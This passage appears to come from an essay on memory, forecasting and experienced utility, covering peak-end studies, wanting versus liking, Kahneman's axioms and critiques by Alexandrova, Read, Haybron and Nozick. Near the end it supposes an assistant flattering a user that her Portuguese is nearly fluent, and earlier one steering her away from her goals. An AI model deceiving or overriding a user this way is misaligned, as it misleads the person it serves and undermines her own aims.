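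Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, tested a more complicated experience in the laboratory. Forty students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes that casts the viewer as a newly awakened android. Two scientists greet the android with delight, then one kills the other and shuts the android down. The students rated the film as a whole straight afterwards and again about a week later.

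| Predictor of the overall rating | Variation explained straight afterwards | Variation explained a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive part | 41.9% | 24.2% |
| Average of most positive and last parts | not significant | 29.1% |
| Average of all parts | 29.3% | 46.2% |

Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule doesn't extend to rich, varied experiences. Their results give some support to this, but 40 students are too few to be confident about how the predictors rank, and the ranking changed within a week. The students also gave no ratings during the film. Afterwards they retold the story, and the experimenter divided each retelling into about eleven parts for them to rate. The ratings meant to record their experience were therefore based on memory, and covered only the parts each student had mentioned.

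At the other extreme, some experiences may be too simple for the rule. In 2008 Do, Rupert and Wolford reported that children collecting sweets at Halloween were less happy with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*, tried to reproduce this result in three experiments with 988 people, from toddlers to the very old. In the first experiment, people rated their gift on a seven-point scale.

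| Gift | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Mars bar | 5.72 |
| Lollipop | 4.53 |
| Mars bar, then lollipop | 5.76 |
| Lollipop, then Mars bar | 5.59 |

The peak-end rule predicts a rating of about 5.1 for the Mars bar followed by the lollipop, halfway between the ratings of the two sweets. The actual rating was no lower than that of the Mars bar alone. A second experiment with sweets gave the same result. In a third, with toys, older children were somewhat less pleased when a dull toy followed a good one (5.50 against 6.04), but the difference could have been due to chance. The combined data were almost eight times as probable if the extra gift had no effect as if it lowered satisfaction.

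A plain average doesn't fit these ratings either, since it would also predict about 5.1. A sum doesn't fit them, since two sweets pleased people no more than one. People apparently judged the gift by its better part. But they rated it when they received it, before eating the sweets or playing with the toys, so they had nothing to remember. The experiments are good evidence against the Halloween result but much weaker evidence about how people remember an evening.

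### Do endings matter in themselves?

In 2016 Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis questioned the "end" half of the peak-end rule, arguing that a moment doesn't get extra weight merely because it comes last. They reproduced results that seem to show extra weight on endings, then presented evidence that other processes caused those results.

The best-known experiments can't show whether people give the end of an experience special weight, because adding a milder ending also lowers the average pain. In the cold-water experiment, the average works out to roughly 8.5 in the short trial and 7.8 in the long one, so a student who judged the trials only by average pain could also choose the longer trial.

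A cleaner test keeps the same moments and changes only their order. Mah and Bernstein did that with two sequences of sweets, and the order made no significant difference, though the gifts are a weak test for the reason already given. Fredrickson's finding about farewell conversations fits Tully and Meyvis's view quite well. If an ending matters only for what it means to people, a designer who just added something pleasant to the end of a session might gain very little.

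### Where to expect a gap between memory and experience

When two options last equally long and feelings stay fairly steady during each, the gap should be small. If one of two ordinary evenings was clearly better, Marta will probably remember it as better. If they were nearly equal, she could easily remember the worse one as better, but she would lose little by trusting that memory.

Length is a more serious problem. In the studies of days, weeks and months, everyone judged a period of the same length, so we can't tell from them whether people neglect duration in everyday life. The evidence on duration neglect comes from experiments and procedures of varying length, and in the meta-analysis it clearly supports the effect. If one option gives Marta twenty minutes of mild pleasure and another gives her three hours of it, she may remember them as about equally good, although the second has nine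 times the total utility.

A gap is also likely when a short, intense stretch interrupts a long, dull one, as at the concert. The evidence for this is stronger for bad moments than for good ones. One ugly argument in an otherwise pleasant week of online conversation could lower Marta's opinion of the week out of proportion to its length, while an equally intense moment of delight might not raise it disproportionately.

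People's verdicts also depend on when and how they are asked. Marta's opinion of a film may depend on its best scene if she is asked right after it ends, and on the whole film if she is asked a week later. When asked how happy she is in general, she may draw on recent events and her idea of herself. If she has already answered short surveys during the period in question, asking her to estimate her average answer should produce a figure closer to what she felt at the time.

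## Why do people choose things they enjoy less?

People have to choose before they know how an experience will feel. Someone deciding how to spend an evening relies on her memory of similar evenings, a forecast of this one, an urge to do a particular thing, or a rule about what is worth doing. Each usually leads her to something she enjoys, but any of them can lead her to something she enjoys less than the alternatives. People may also knowingly give up some enjoyment for something they care about more.

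### Choosing from memory

The students who chose the longer cold-water trial picked the one they remembered as milder. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, tested whether memory also guides choices about real holidays. They followed 41 students on trips that lasted eight days on average. Two weeks before leaving, the students predicted how much they would enjoy the trip. During it, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to record how they felt. Four weeks after the trip they rated it from memory, and about a week later they said whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew.

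Students who enjoyed their trips more were keener to repeat them. But when Wirtz and colleagues analysed all the measures together, only remembered enjoyment directly predicted how much students wanted to go again. Enjoyment during the trip mattered because it shaped the memory, and when the two differed, students' wishes matched what they remembered.

Unreliable ratings during the trip don't explain this result, because each student's score averaged dozens of reports and was more reliable than the handful of questions asked afterwards. Timing may explain part of it, since the students rated their memories only a week before saying whether they would go again. With 41 students, the study could also have missed a small direct effect of the experience itself. The students also only stated a wish to go again, which is weaker evidence than a booking.

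Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Kahneman reported in 1999 that people could enjoy a varied sequence of songs less than a repetitive one while listening, but remember it more favourably. Someone who chose her next playlist from memory would then pick the one she had enjoyed less.

### Wrong forecasts

Memory helps less with a new job or a move to another city, so people have to predict how they will feel. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert's review *Affective Forecasting* (2003) divides these predictions into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong they will be and how long they will last. A person can get some parts right and others wrong. Someone who expects to be pleased by a promotion is probably right, but may be wrong to think she will still be pleased a year later.

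One source of error is the focusing illusion, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one is thinking about. In 1998 David Schkade and Kahneman asked large samples of students in the American Midwest and southern California how satisfied they were with their lives. Other students estimated how satisfied a similar student in one of the two regions would be. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their own lives, but students from both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied.

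California's better climate accounted for much of this mistaken expectation. People comparing California with Ohio think of the weather because it is an obvious difference. But someone who lives in California spends most of the day thinking about coursework, friends and errands, as she would in Ohio. The study didn't follow anyone who moved, so it shows that people had mistaken beliefs about places, but not that those beliefs led anyone to a bad choice.

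People also underestimate how well they will adapt. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) compared 49 patients receiving kidney dialysis with 49 healthy people, asking both groups about their mood several times a day for a week. The patients' average mood was about as good as the healthy group's, though healthy people had expected dialysis patients to feel much worse. The patients also overestimated how much happier they would have been if they had never fallen ill, so living with the condition hadn't fully corrected the error. Patients who were struggling most may have been less likely to take part, which would make adaptation look more complete than it is.

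In 1998, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues found a similar error in predictions about careers. Assistant professors expected the decision on tenure, a permanent post, to make a large difference to their happiness over the following five years. But among people who had already received their decision, those refused tenure were about as happy as those who got it. Gilbert and his colleagues think people fail to foresee how well they will explain a disappointment away.

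Comparing options side by side can also distort a forecast of how much someone will enjoy them. Hsee and Zhang (2004) consider a choice between a tedious job at $70,000 and an interesting one at $60,000. The extra $10,000 stands out when someone compares the offers. But a person who takes the tedious job will no longer be comparing two salaries, and will still face the tedium every day.

Their experiments included a smaller version of this choice. Some participants chose between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a large chocolate and recalling a success while eating a small one. Most chose the large chocolate. Others were assigned one of the two tasks, and those who recalled a success were happier. A menu of recommended films also puts options side by side, so differences in star ratings or length may influence which film people choose more than how much they enjoy it.

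Schwarz and Xu (2011) argue in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?* that people fail to learn from such mistakes because their expectations, choices and memories tend to agree with one another, which hides what they could have learned from the experience. The spring-break study gives some support for this. Students who had expected a better trip remembered a better one, even after Wirtz and colleagues accounted for how the students had felt during it.

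Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert found the same problem after the 2000 American presidential election. Supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore overestimated how much the result would affect their general happiness. Later they remembered feeling about as strongly as they had predicted, so they had no reason to think their forecasts had been wrong.

### Wanting without liking

A person may also feel drawn to something she neither remembers fondly nor expects to enjoy. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explain this by separating wanting from liking. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives. They use "wanting", usually in quotation marks, to mean a pull towards a reward, often triggered by something associated with it, such as the smell of a bakery. This pull differs from a considered desire, such as wanting to learn Portuguese, and it can influence a person without her noticing.

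In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food and drugs. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal.

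Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made the rats work harder for food and eat more of it, but they showed no more signs of liking it. Drugs that suppress dopamine similarly reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

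Robinson and Berridge use the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. In susceptible people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. They come to want the drug more and more, though they may like it no more than before, or even less. The change can last for months or years after they stop using the drug. This would explain why some people relapse long after withdrawal has ended and without expecting much pleasure.

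On one day of a laboratory study, for example, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak to produce any pleasure they could feel or any measurable effect on the heart. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Other researchers argue that people keep taking drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that this happens but point out that many people relapse when they aren't distressed. Still others treat addiction as a habit that continues automatically. Robinson and Berridge reply that people with addictions often have to find new ways to get money and drugs, which takes more than habit. This is a good argument that habit isn't the whole explanation, though the final act of lighting a cigarette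 could still be automatic.

It is less certain how much this split between wanting and liking matters outside addiction. Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that people normally want things because they find them rewarding. In his view, the clearest splits come from artificial interference with dopamine or from conditions such as addiction. Robinson and Berridge report that even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40 percent become addicted.

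Robinson and Berridge cite an experiment in which happy or angry faces, flashed too briefly for ordinary adults to notice, changed how much they wanted a drink. This suggests that an unnoticed cue can alter desire, but not that people wanted a drink they didn't like. A similar process may lead someone to keep opening an app she no longer enjoys, and researchers have looked for signs of it among users of AI companions. But boredom, habit or the hope of a message could also explain her behaviour, so heavy use alone is poor evidence of wanting without liking.

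### Following a rule or an impulse

Sometimes people predict correctly which option they will enjoy more and then choose the other one. MindBlog's *Why don't we choose what makes us happy?* (2006) summarises a 2006 review by Christopher Hsee and Reid Hastie, which gives two main causes for people not choosing what makes them happy, biased predictions and failures to follow predictions. People fail to follow a prediction when they give in to an impulse or apply a rule that doesn't suit the case.

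In an experiment published in 1999, Hsee showed how a rule can override people's forecasts of what they will enjoy. He asked people to imagine choosing between two free chocolates. One was small, heart-shaped and worth 50 cents. The other was four times as big, worth $2 and shaped like a cockroach. About two thirds said they would choose the cockroach, but fewer than half thought they would enjoy it more.

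In *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues found that people favoured the option with the better price, specifications or function more often when deciding than when predicting what they would enjoy. The researchers call this "lay rationalism" and conclude that people can give too little weight to feelings when making decisions.

People can choose the less enjoyable option even when they are told which one they expect to enjoy more. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine having paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be refunded. Of 61 people, 33 chose Michigan. Having paid more for that trip was no reason to choose it, because both payments were already lost.

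Such rules have a purpose. Someone who hates wasting money will probably buy fewer tickets she can't use, and the bigger of two chocolates is usually the better deal. People go wrong when they follow a rule where its usual benefit is missing. A rule can reduce someone's enjoyment on one occasion and still serve her well over a lifetime, so it is hard to call a single choice a mistake without knowing about her other choices.

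People who act on impulse make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to how they feel now. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as chocolate or crisps. Some chose when hungry and others after eating, and some would receive the snack at a time of day when they were usually hungry. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack in advance.

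| | Will probably be hungry next week | Will probably be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers took next week's hunger into account, but their present hunger also influenced their choices. This was another forecasting error, because their present hunger had no bearing on what they would want in a week. A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let them choose again, and many who had picked fruit took an unhealthy snack instead. They seem to have switched on impulse, but they may not have enjoyed the snack less, since a chocolate bar may well be more pleasant to eat than an apple. If switching was a mistake, it was because of what came afterwards, such as regret or poorer health.

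### Giving up happiness for something else

People may have good reasons for choosing what they expect to enjoy less, although Hsee and his colleagues treat such choices as errors. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 Americans to investigate what those reasons might be. The sample consisted of three groups: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample and students at Cornell University. Each person considered one or more imaginary choices. One was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six.

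Most people said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers matched 83 percent of the time, but the students' answers show that this rate depended heavily on what was at stake. The table leaves out people who expected to be equally happy with either option.

| First option or second option | Answers matched | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
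|---|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Going home to family or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

In the more important decisions, the mismatches went mostly one way. More than a third of the students thought they would be happier following a passion but would choose the practical career, while only 3 percent said the reverse. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people were more likely to choose the money than to think it would make them happier. If people had merely answered carelessly, the mismatches should have gone both ways about equally often, as they did with the fruit.

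To find out what else people cared about, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness was by far the best predictor of choice. With the other aspects held constant, a one-point difference in predicted happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.46-point difference on the six-point choice scale. The next largest figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

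These other aims had a modest influence overall. Predicted happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, and adding all eleven aspects raised this to 41 percent. The other aims mattered much more in the career decision, where happiness alone explained 24 percent of the variation and adding the other aspects raised this to 37 percent. Family happiness, purpose and status all had a clear influence on that choice.

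Some of the mismatches came from the survey's design. Asking the same person which option she would choose and which she expected to make her happier may have encouraged her to give different answers. When different people answered the two questions, the average difference between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points, so about two thirds of the gap remained.

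These surveys also can't show what people would do in real life, or how happy the options would actually make them. Someone might say she would take the $140,000 job, then turn it down when she saw the rota. Most of the happiness questions were about life as a whole, which is broader than how enjoyable each moment would be. In the Denver sample, choices matched predicted life satisfaction more often than predicted happiness (89 against 83 percent of the time). Predictions of moment-to-moment pleasure might match choices less often, though when students were asked the closest question, about happiness in the few minutes after choosing, their answers matched their choices about as often as their answers about life as a whole did.

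### Mistakes and other aims

Hsee's account and that of Benjamin and colleagues can both explain the same answers. A student who expects to be happier as a musician but chooses accountancy might be overvaluing a high salary, or she might want to support her parents. Benjamin and colleagues asked the students whether any such mismatches in their answers had been mistakes, and only 7 percent said yes. In response to a separate question, 23 percent thought they would regret them.

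Those answers suggest that most students stood by their choices, but don't prove the choices were sound. People may believe in a bad rule they follow, and they can't tell when a memory is false. The cocaine users were wrong even about which button they had pressed more often. In 28 percent of cases, what people said they would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose, which could reflect weak self-control. The other aims still mattered after Benjamin and colleagues left those cases out, so self-control can't explain the whole gap.

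Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) point out in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* that anyone who wants to help people avoid errors needs a standard other than their choices for judging how well they are doing.

Suppose Marta spends every Tuesday evening on an online Portuguese course, although she would enjoy a film more. She may remember the course as more fun than it was because last week's lesson ended with a joke. She may expect tonight's lesson to be livelier than it will be. A reminder on her phone may trigger an urge to open the course, or she may go because she has paid for it and hates waste. How her assistant might help depends on the reason. A record of how she felt during earlier lessons could correct her memory or her forecast. It would do little about the urge, but changing the reminders might. If she is worried about waste, the assistant might help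 by pointing out that the money is gone whether she attends or not.

But Marta may know how dull the lessons are and take them because she wants to talk to her neighbours when she goes back to Lisbon. Her attendance would look the same either way. An assistant that took her boredom as proof of a mistake and steered her towards films would make her Tuesdays more pleasant but leave her unable to hold the conversations she was studying for. Even when she is mistaken, whether the assistant should do more than tell her is a separate question.

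## What is the case for serving experience as it is lived?

An assistant that served Marta's lived experience would judge her Tuesdays by how the hours felt at the time. It would favour the option with the higher total utility, even if she later remembered the other one more fondly or would have picked it herself. To do this, it needs a way to combine many moments into one figure. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues set out the assumptions a person has to accept for adding moments up to make sense.

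### Rules for adding up moments

The theory starts from a utility profile, a record of instant utility at every moment of an episode, like the curve Edgeworth's machine would have drawn. If f is Marta's profile for a dinner and g is her profile for the walk home, then f ⊕ g is the profile for the dinner followed by the walk. The symbol ≽ means "has at least as much total utility as", and ~ means "has the same total utility as". The theory has four axioms, or basic assumptions.

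| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral time | Adding a neutral stretch, n, leaves the total unchanged | f ⊕ n ~ f |
| Improvement | Raising instant utility never lowers the total | If f(t) ≥ g(t) at every moment, then f ≽ g |
| Separate periods | If one stretch is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after | If f ≽ g, then f ⊕ h ≽ g ⊕ h and h ⊕ f ≽ h ⊕ g |
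| Equal steps | Raising two profiles by the same amount, for the same length of time, doesn't change which is better | If f ≽ g, then f′ ≽ g′, where f′ and g′ are f and g each raised by c for equally long |

The neutral-time axiom rules out ranking episodes of different lengths by their average. If Marta has an hour at +6 and then a neutral hour at 0, her total stays at 6 but her average falls to 3.

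The first theorem uses neutral time, improvement and separate periods, plus a technical condition that tiny changes in feeling never make the ranking jump. These hold if and only if there is a function v, which never decreases and has v(0) = 0, such that the better profile is always the one with the larger value of

∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here v converts each rating into an amount of value, and the integral adds up that value over the episode. The ratings only have to rank moments and mark the neutral point.

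The theorem guarantees that some v exists but doesn't determine which. A calm evening might have four hours at +2, and an exciting one might have one hour at +8 followed by three neutral hours. If v(u) = u, the two evenings tie at 8. If v is the square root of u for pleasant moments, the calm evening scores higher, by about 5.7 to 2.8, and if v is the square of u, the exciting one scores higher, by 64 to 16. To find the right v, somebody has to judge how many hours at +2 would make up for one hour at +8, so even a perfect record of Marta's feelings wouldn't be enough to give her total.

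The second theorem removes this freedom by assuming equal steps. Neutral time, improvement and equal steps all hold if and only if the better profile is the one with the larger plain integral, ∫ u(t) dt. If the first half of an evening is at level x and the second half is neutral, equal steps implies that raising the first half by e does exactly as much good as raising the second half by e. So v(x + e) = v(x) + v(e), and the only never-decreasing functions with that property are straight lines through zero. The theorem doesn't need to assume separate periods, because equal steps implies it.

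Marta's holiday total of 172 relied on this stronger version, which treats raising an hour from −8 to −7 as worth as much as raising one from +7 to +8. Someone who thinks relieving misery matters more than increasing delight can reject equal steps and still use the first theorem, with a v steeper below zero.

### Why order drops out and extra pain never helps

Both theorems imply that the order of moments makes no difference. Suppose we divide Marta's evening into equal slots. The separate-periods axiom lets us score each slot by itself and add the scores. The neutral-time axiom implies that a pleasant hour followed by a neutral one is worth the same as those two hours in reverse, because the neutral hour adds nothing in either position. The same scoring rule must therefore apply to every slot, and the total depends only on how long Marta spends at each level of feeling.

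Many people would disagree, because they think a life that begins in misery and ends in contentment is better than the reverse. The theory can explain part of this, because hope, relief and disappointment are feelings too. If an airport queue on the last day spoils Marta's mood more than the same queue on the first day, her ratings and their total will be lower. But anyone who still prefers the happy ending when the ratings are the same has to reject the theory.

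The conclusion that extra pain never makes an episode better is harder to reject. Let p be a stretch of pain that follows an episode f. The improvement axiom implies that f ⊕ p can't be better than f followed by a neutral stretch of the same length. The neutral-time axiom implies that f followed by a neutral stretch is exactly as good as f. So f ⊕ p can't be better than f, and the students who chose the longer cold-water trial broke this rule. The proof doesn't use equal steps or separate periods, so doubts about putting exact numbers on feelings don't justify their choice.

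### Why every moment should count

The simplest argument for serving experienced utility is that people live through every moment, whether or not they remember it. A shock hurts an amnesiac even if he has forgotten it by morning. If only remembered pain mattered, a hospital could replace anaesthetics with a drug that erased patients' memory of the operation, which seems clearly wrong.

Kahneman and colleagues report that everyone agrees duration is relevant once someone draws attention to it, and that nearly everyone chose the shorter trial when they saw the profiles side by side. This suggests that ordinary people, not only economists, accept total utility as a standard when they think about duration, even though they neglect duration when they choose from memory.

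Duration matters most when an episode mixes pleasure and pain. Suppose Marta spends three and a half hours online in mild irritation, at −1, and then half an hour in delight, at +6. Weighting each rating by its duration gives a total of (3.5 × −1) + (0.5 × 6), or −0.5, but by the peak-end rule she would remember the evening as a +6. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this kind of duration neglect partly explains why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

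Total utility also gives today and tomorrow equal weight. People making decisions give more weight to what is about to happen than to what will happen later. Suppose Marta stays up for two hours at +4 and then spends four hours at −3 the next day, when she would otherwise have slept and then had a neutral morning. The total is 8 − 12, or −4. If she gives tomorrow's feelings half weight, the total becomes 8 − 6, or +2, and staying up looks like a good idea. Most economists consider such discounting compatible with rationality. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the date on which someone evaluates an experience does not affect how much pleasure or pain it contained.

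A record of lived experience also avoids the errors people make when they remember and predict. Kahneman and colleagues describe one such error, in which people judge a lasting state by the change that leads to it. For example, they judge years of living with paraplegia by imagining the tragedy of becoming paraplegic. Reports from people who have lived with a condition for some time avoid this error.

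But such a record covers only the past. If Marta has never tried a pottery class, her assistant has to predict how she would feel there, perhaps from how she felt on other evenings or from other people's reports. Its forecast may be better than hers, but it can still be wrong, and in different ways.

A recommender that counts only the time people spend using it could also misuse the total. A third hour of videos at +1 raises the total for Marta's session, even if she would otherwise have spent that hour at +5 on the phone to a friend. A fair comparison would cover her whole evening, with and without that third hour. Neutral hours add nothing to the total, but they use up time that could have been pleasant. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) made spending little time in a neutral state a condition of a happy month, because life is short.

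### What one rating has to contain

The separate-periods axiom applies to feelings rather than activities. Whether Marta would rather go for a strenuous walk or read a book this afternoon depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues use much the same example and accept that activities can't be valued separately. The example is consistent with their axiom because if tennis has tired Marta out, the walk will feel worse, and her lower ratings during the walk already include the effect of the tennis.

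This defence works only if instant utility contains every effect of earlier and later events. A recommender therefore can't give each video a fixed score and add the scores up. A comedy sketch might be worth +5 to Marta after a dull day and nothing after six other sketches. The system has to predict her feelings over the whole sequence, and if the sketches keep her up late, it also has to count the next morning. The scale must also stay the same throughout. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this is unlikely when situations differ radically, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

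Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, doubts that these requirements can be met in practice. His comprehensiveness condition requires a measure to capture everything that matters in how a moment feels. Someone at a party who is asked how happy she is may report only how much she is enjoying the party, leaving out her excitement about a new puppy or her worry about a medical test. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

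An assistant could reduce this problem by asking Marta how she feels overall instead of how she likes the film. She would still have to combine several feelings into one number in a few seconds, and there may be no single quality that all pleasures share. But comparisons don't always need a complete measure. If two versions of a medical procedure differ in pain but not in fear or hope, a pain scale is enough to rank them.

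Read's other condition is personal independence. An episode meets it if we could add it to a life without changing any other episode. Read says he can't think of an example, and that painful colonoscopies certainly don't qualify. The Toronto trial supports him. If the gentler ending made patients more likely to return, the extra minute of discomfort may have led to a later examination that caught a cancer early. Adding up a patient's experience only until they left the room would have missed this effect, the most important one.

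We can follow the effects for longer, but some will fall outside the period we measure unless it covers the person's whole life. This leads Read to conclude, provisionally, that there may be few or no cases where we can confidently use total utility to say that one episode is better than another.

That is too pessimistic for small choices. An assistant can compare two films even if both affect the rest of Marta's life, as long as those effects are roughly equal, or small compared with the difference in how much she enjoys the films. This will often be true of two comedies, but rarely of two jobs or of a habit she repeats every night for years.

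### "Objective happiness" and its critics

In his 1999 chapter, Kahneman extended the moment-by-moment approach from single episodes to happiness in general. He proposed that a person's "objective happiness" over some period depends on the instant utility she experiences during it. It is calculated by applying a rule to her reports of that utility, so her overall opinion of the period doesn't affect the result. He concluded that people often don't know how happy they are. He also argued that governments should try to raise objective happiness rather than people's satisfaction with their lives.

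Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, objects that this prevents people from revising their view of their own past for good reasons. She imagines being elated when a rival fails and later feeling ashamed of it. She may then decide that she wasn't really happy at that moment, however good it felt. Likewise, a mountaineer may decide that a long, gruelling expedition was as good as life gets because he loves mountains, however he rated his experience on the way up.

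Kahneman could reply that the shame counts too, since it is unpleasant and lowers the total when it comes. Alexandrova anticipates this reply and says it misses the point, because the person who revises her view is saying that she wasn't doing well earlier, as well as that she feels bad now.

The reply is weaker still when somebody deceives us. Alexandrova borrows a case from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, in which a woman is happy with a partner who is secretly using her. When she finds out, she may decide that those years weren't good after all. Her distress lowers her total from that day on, but the happy years keep their high score. If she never finds out, the deception doesn't lower her total. An assistant could do something similar by telling Marta every Tuesday that her Portuguese is nearly fluent. Her total utility would fall if she went back to Lisbon and couldn't follow a conversation,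 but if she never went back, the flattery might raise it.

Alexandrova accepts that later reflection can't change how a past moment felt. So she can accept total utility as a measure of feeling while denying that feeling is all there is to well-being. She suggests that researchers could take a person through the record of her experiences and let her revise it in light of her values. That would respect the person's judgement, but it would also let the errors of memory back in. Alexandrova acknowledges this trade-off between accuracy about experience and accuracy on reflection.

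Other critics question what Kahneman measures at each moment. He suggested that instant utility is best understood as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or interrupt her current experience. According to Zimmerman's review of Fred Feldman's 2010 book *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?*, the philosopher objects that wanting an experience to continue isn't the same as being happy. Someone who thrives on variety may enjoy an experience without wanting it to go on, and someone may want an unpleasant experience to go on out of curiosity.

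This objection matters for recommenders because a person who can't stop scrolling is strongly disposed to continue, whether or not she likes what she sees. If that disposition counted as instant utility, viewing time would be a fair measure of lived experience, and wanting without liking would be mistaken for pleasure. The solution is to ask how pleasant or unpleasant the moment feels. The 1997 theory already defines instant utility this way, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

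Feldman accepts that happiness can be added up. On his account, a person's happiness at a moment is the sum of how pleased or displeased she is about the things she has in mind, and her happiness over a period can be the total of those moments. Zimmerman is less sure that happiness can be added up, even in principle. He imagines Joe, who takes pleasure in something and is equally displeased with himself for doing so. Feldman's sum for Joe is zero, but Zimmerman thinks Joe is unhappy, because his displeasure at the pleasure seems to take priority over it. Marta might feel like this about an hour of celebrity gossip, and a single rating of how the hour felt could easily miss it.

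Daniel Haybron (2001) makes a more basic complaint in *Happiness and pleasure*. He argues that accounts of happiness as pleasure include too much, since many pleasures have nothing to do with how happy someone is. They also leave out how a person is disposed to feel, which is part of happiness. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) compares happiness to health. A person with an anxiety disorder may feel relaxed after a massage but is still prone to become anxious again. Haybron thinks treating happiness as a series of pleasant experiences is a category mistake, like treating a car's condition as a list of the noises it has made.

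Rossi (2018) accepts much of Haybron's theory but rejects both of these points. He argues that sensory pleasures are similar enough to emotions to count towards happiness, and that a mere tendency towards certain moods shouldn't count. In practice, a tendency to be anxious usually produces anxious moments anyway, so it will lower the total if the record is long enough, though a record of one evening could miss it. An assistant that asked Marta how she felt only while she was using it might conclude that she was thriving, even in a month when she relaxed at no other time.

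Haybron is still right about someone whose anxiety never surfaces because nothing happens to set it off. Her experience from moment to moment is as good as anyone's, but she is more vulnerable than it suggests. This is a good reason not to call total utility "happiness", but a weaker reason not to use total utility to compare two ways of spending an evening, since neither is likely to change her underlying anxiety much.

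### The experience machine and van Gogh

Even a perfect measure of experience might leave out things that matter. Robert Nozick made the best-known argument for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. A life in the machine would have more total utility than almost any real life. But Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

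One reply is that people may refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. If they are only reluctant to change, their refusal is weak evidence about what is good for them. But they may be attached to their actual friends and work, which the machine would take away while leaving them the feeling of having both, and in that case their refusal supports Nozick.

A hedonist can also say that people who refuse the machine are making a mistake, or are sacrificing their own good for something else they value. People do knowingly give up happiness for other aims, as the job and career choices in the previous section showed. This reply may save hedonism as a theory of what is good for a person, but someone designing an assistant still has to decide whether to serve Marta's good in this narrow sense or the things she cares about.

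Read discusses a less exotic case, the Vincent van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master his craft and got no reward for it. His experience from moment to moment might well have been worse than that of someone with a pleasant, unremarkable life, yet he might have preferred his own life. Part of its value lies in what his paintings have given other people, which a measure of his own experience isn't meant to include. But he might have wanted to paint well even if nobody saw the results. An assistant that talked him into a steadier trade could have raised his total utility while taking away what he most wanted to do.

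Some philosophers think that certain things are good for people regardless of what they feel or want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passive but contented couch potato who, on this view, isn't doing well. This is a weaker objection to serving experience than van Gogh's case, because an assistant acting on it would have to overrule the man's wishes as well as his feelings, whereas with van Gogh it would only have to respect his wishes.

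### The separate value judgement

Early in their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already picked out experience as a standard for judging outcomes. They say that such cases certainly exist but don't cover every human outcome. The axioms specify how to add up experience in those cases, but they can't show that the value judgment was right.

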